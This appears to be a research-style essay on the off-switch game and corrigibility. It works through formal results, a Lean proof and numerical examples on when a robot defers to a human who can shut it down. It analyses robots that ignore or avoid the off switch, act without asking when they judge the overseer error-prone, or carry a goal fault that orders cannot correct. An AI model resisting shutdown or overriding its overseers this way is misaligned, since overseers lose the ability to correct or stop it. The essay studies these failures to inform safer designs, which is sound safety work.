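- It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either lets the action go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

The robot wants whatever is best for the human. Suppose she lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. If U is 0 or more, deferring yields U, which equals acting and is no worse than switching off. If U is negative, deferring yields 0, which equals switching off and is better than acting. Deferring is therefore at least as good as either alternative in every case, so it is at least as good on average, whatever probabilities the robot assigns to the cases. In Lean, with whole-number values, the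 case-by-case part looks like this:

```
theorem deferring_is_no_worse {World : Type}
    (U deferring : World → Int)
    (approves : ∀ w, 0 ≤ U w → deferring w = U w)
    (stops    : ∀ w, U w < 0 → deferring w = 0) :
    ∀ w, U w ≤ deferring w ∧ 0 ≤ deferring w := by
  intro w
  by_cases h : 0 ≤ U w
  · have := approves w h; omega
  · have := stops w (by omega); omega
```

The lines `approves` and `stops` state that the human judges correctly. The proof has no premise about the robot's uncertainty and doesn't need one. The stronger result that deferring is strictly better than the alternatives does require the robot to think that U could be positive or negative. If the robot is certain which it is, deferring only ties with the best alternative, which gives the robot no reason to keep the switch.

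The argument as a whole needs these premises:

| Premise | What may happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The robot's only aim is the human's good | It gains from an action that she would stop |
| The human knows what the action is worth to her | She stops a good action or approves a bad one |
| She always chooses correctly given what she knows | She makes the same mistakes for a different reason |
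| Asking her costs nothing | The robot acts without asking, to save the cost |
| There is only one decision | The robot stays on in order to try something else |
| The robot believes all this and picks the option with the highest expected value | It acts even though the human is a perfect judge |

The last premise makes the result depend on what the robot believes about the human, even if that belief is false. The robot will defer to her if it wrongly thinks she is infallible, but may not if it wrongly thinks she is careless. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a robot might not defer: it might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn our actual preferences.

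### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 8 − 2 = 6 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 8, because she stops the action whenever it is bad. If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, deferring is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × 10 × p = 8 − 10p

This exceeds 6 only if p is below 0.2. The robot does not know p, so it has to rely on an estimate, which can be wrong in either direction:

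| True error rate | Robot's estimate | What the robot does | Average value | Value of the other choice | How often a bad action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | Defers | 5 | 6 | 6% |
| 5% | 30% | Acts | 6 | 7.5 | 20% |

In the first row, the robot overrates the human and loses 1 on average, because she stops too many good actions. Bad actions still happen less often than if it had ignored her. In the second row, it underrates her, and bad actions go ahead 20% of the time instead of 1%. Engineers who do not fully trust the robot's estimates should therefore prefer the first error.

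The robot's confidence in its own plan matters just as much. If it thinks the action is good with probability g, acting is worth 20g − 10 and deferring is worth 10g − 10p. Deferring wins only when p is less than 1 − g, in other words when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Highest human error rate at which deferring is no worse than acting |
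|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is good will act without deferring to the human if it thinks there is any chance the human would wrongly stop it. But its certainty may be misplaced. If the action is good only 80% of the time and the human errs 1% of the time, the robot's average payoff is 6 if it acts without deferring and 7.9 if it defers.

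As the robot learns what people want, its uncertainty shrinks, and so does its reason to defer. This can cause harm if some of what it has learned is false. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces this objection, called "fully updated deference", to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for different error rates on good and bad actions. Suppose the human stops a good action with probability q and approves a bad one with probability r. In the example, deferring is worth 8(1 − q) − 2r, which is more than acting is worth only if 4q + r is below 1. If an overseer stops every bad action but also 30% of the good ones, deferring to her is worth 5.6 and acting is worth 6. The robot would therefore bypass her, although many people would want someone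 that cautious in charge of the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. With one setting, a human errs about 12% of the time when 10 is at stake and 2% when 20 is. The researchers accept that some people should not have the switch, such as a toddler alone in a self-driving car. They also warn that designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use.

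### A careful human who lacks information

A human can be perfectly rational and still give the wrong answer because the robot knows something she does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

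| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to her on average. With version 2.0 she should agree, because it is worth +2. The overall average is 1. Even though the human makes no errors of reasoning, the assistant's best policy is to run legacy code without asking her and to ask only about modern code, which raises the average to 7/4.

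If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could approve only the two combinations with positive values, for an average of 2. Always asking would then be best. This repair adds two premises, that the assistant's message is true and that she understands it.

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human does not. But if each still knows something relevant that the other does not, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. Adding a limited communication channel can have the same effect.

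### A robot with an error in its goal

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the programmers make a mistake. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a human wants by interacting with her. In Carey's games, a safe option is worth 1 to everyone, and a risky one is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. The robot does not know which kind of person it is serving. There is a 10% chance that its code contains a sign error that turns the −50 into +54.

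A faulty robot prefers the risky option whatever the person is like. Since it expects her to choose well apart from rare slips, it can only interpret an order to stop as a slip. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the person loses 50, which takes 2.5 off the average. Nobody can gain more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders people give. Carey then tries several kinds of off switch:

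| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average the human can get |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| The code forces it to obey | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| The code forces it to obey, but it can avoid places where the switch works | Avoids them | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot with no fault | 0 |
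| As above, with compensation for the reward it loses, and avoiding the switch has a small cost | Shuts down when told | Positive |
| The same compensation, but avoiding the switch brings a small gain | Avoids the switch | Negative |

The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is still valid, but a faulty robot does not satisfy its premises. Such a robot misunderstands what the human wants, and no order from her can correct the misunderstanding. In the original game, a robot that waits lets the human decide whether to switch it off, whereas Carey's first robot hears her order and then decides whether to obey.

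Testing the robot's predictions may not reveal the fault. Carey considers a robot that at first does whatever the human suggests, and later acts on its own if it has predicted her suggestions accurately. Suppose it records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict her perfectly while she suggests the good one, then choose the bad one when it acts on its own.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. A proof about the module's code would not depend on whether the robot has the right goal. But the rest of the system must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module, and nobody can prove that by examining the module alone.

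Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, reply that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, and that the creators of the framework never claimed to have solved Carey's problem. (A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down.) They agree that a confident but mistaken robot is dangerous. For example, if it is sure that you love vanilla ice cream, it may attribute your request for chocolate to a bias.

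Their own examples change the game but keep the robot's goal the same. With 100 rounds, a robot told to shut down after its first proposal does better by doing nothing for a round and then proposing something else. If the human can also answer "wait", the robot obeys again, because she would choose "wait" if she wanted another proposal. She is more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single action, which gives the robot more reason to ignore her. The robot could ask about each small step, but a household robot that asks before picking up every mug would be useless. In the example with values of +10 and −10, if each question subtracts c from the total value, asking even a perfect judge is worthwhile only when c is below 2.

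Freedman and Gleave note that their disobedient robots mostly pause or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. That suggestion is reasonable for their examples, but it does not help with Carey's faulty robot, which takes the harmful option.

### Rewarding deference directly

*The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three discouraging theorems. They suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

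Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards the robot for waiting instead of relying on its uncertainty. The robot adds up five weighted scores: for waiting for the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and being useful. The weights are set so that no gain in usefulness can make up for a failure to wait. Nayebi proves that in a single round this robot always waits, however often the human errs. If she errs half the time in the example above, the robot still defers and gets an average of 3, instead of the 6 it would get by acting.

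Nayebi proves that deference and benefit are independent, since a robot can defer perfectly and still do harm on average. To prove a benefit, he uses a result from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) that requires three conditions. The robot must obey, the human must be vigilant (she switches it off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown), and shutdown must be worth at least 0 on average. Nayebi's design ensures that the robot obeys, but vigilance is close to the original premise that the human judges correctly.

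Nayebi extends the results to robots that have learned their scores imperfectly. In his abstract, he describes the error as a mean-squared error, a kind of average, whereas the theorems limit the largest error in any possible history. Tests on sample conversations can estimate an average but cannot rule out a badly scored case that nobody tested.

His theorem about many rounds has two further limitations, which are our own inferences from its printed conditions and do not come from the literature. Let B be the greatest usefulness possible in a round, and g the lowest expected usefulness in any round without a safety violation. The theorem guarantees a benefit only if g is at least B. Since g cannot exceed B, the two must be equal, and the formula then allows no error. The guarantee therefore covers only a robot that learns and plans perfectly and is always as useful as possible.

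The other limitation is that the theorem applies only if γ, the factor by which the robot discounts each later round, is below 0.1, so the robot must count the next round less than a tenth as much as the current one. This limit follows from the theorem's conditions. Every safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the usefulness weight multiplied by B. The smallest margin is less than α₄, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and the other conditions make that sum more than 4.5α₄, so 9γ must be less than 1 − γ. With γ that small, the theorem's upper bound on the chance of a violation grows more than tenfold with each extra round.

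Nayebi also considers attackers who alter the robot. He proves that no program can decide, for every altered robot, whether it will ever misbehave, although a verifier can check a limited number of steps.

### What a proof assistant would add

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give short proofs by hand, and a proof assistant would have caught some slips. Let π be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. For a robot that is certain of U, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is −U(1 − π) if U is positive and Uπ if U is negative. Neither can be above 0. The paper swaps these two expressions, which would make the advantage never negative, so even a robot certain of U would have no reason to bypass a careless human. The paper's text correctly concludes the opposite.

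According to the same result, a robot that is certain of U should defer if and only if the human is rational. But if the robot is certain that U is 0, deferring is optimal whatever the human does. A Lean proof would need an extra condition to exclude this case.

Lean would accept Nayebi's guarantee of a benefit over many rounds even though it is nearly vacuous, just as Isabelle accepted Singh's proof about lying. Lean also would not test whether a tired overseer satisfies `approves` and `stops`.

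### Evidence about the human

Freedman and Gleave's figure of 10% for human error is only an illustration. To measure a real overseer's error rate, engineers could mix proposals of known value into her normal work. Suppose she stops 10 of 100 good proposals and approves 30 of 100 bad ones. Then 4q + r is 0.7, and deferring to her is worth 6.6 in the example, slightly more than acting.

Her approval rate alone would not reveal her error rate. An overseer who approves 74% of proposals may be a perfect judge of proposals of which 74% are good, or she may err 10% of the time on proposals of which 80% are good, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 is also 0.74. To distinguish these cases, engineers need another way of knowing which proposals were good, but the game assumes that only she knows what she wants. They could use cases with an obvious answer, such as a plan to delete her only copy of a file she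 needs, or ask her to reconsider some decisions later with more time and information. Either way, the measured error rate may not apply to a more capable robot, whose plans she would find harder to judge.

### Evidence about the robot's beliefs

The robot's behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Suppose two robots both believe their overseer errs 1% of the time, but one is 80% confident in its plans and the other 98%. Both defer in every test. If they then learn that a new overseer errs 5% of the time, the first still defers, but the second acts without asking because it now thinks she is more likely to be wrong than it is.

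*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for AI systems. In its example, a medical system has learned that one treatment works for 60% of patients and another for 40%. Two different internal models fit all the observed data, including the patients' blood pressure, but they give different predictions if all patients take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, the first treatment would then work for 80% of patients and the second for 20%. Under the other, the figures would be 40% and 80%. An observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the system would choose.

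An observer can sometimes use a system's past behaviour to rule out a decision in new circumstances. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this, which is easier to meet if those circumstances were common in the earlier data. They assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original setting and chooses what it expects to be best, so their result would not cover Carey's robot that confuses two actions. The obvious way to distinguish the two robots above is to include tests with overseers the robots know make mistakes 5% of the time, since only the less confident robot would keep deferring.
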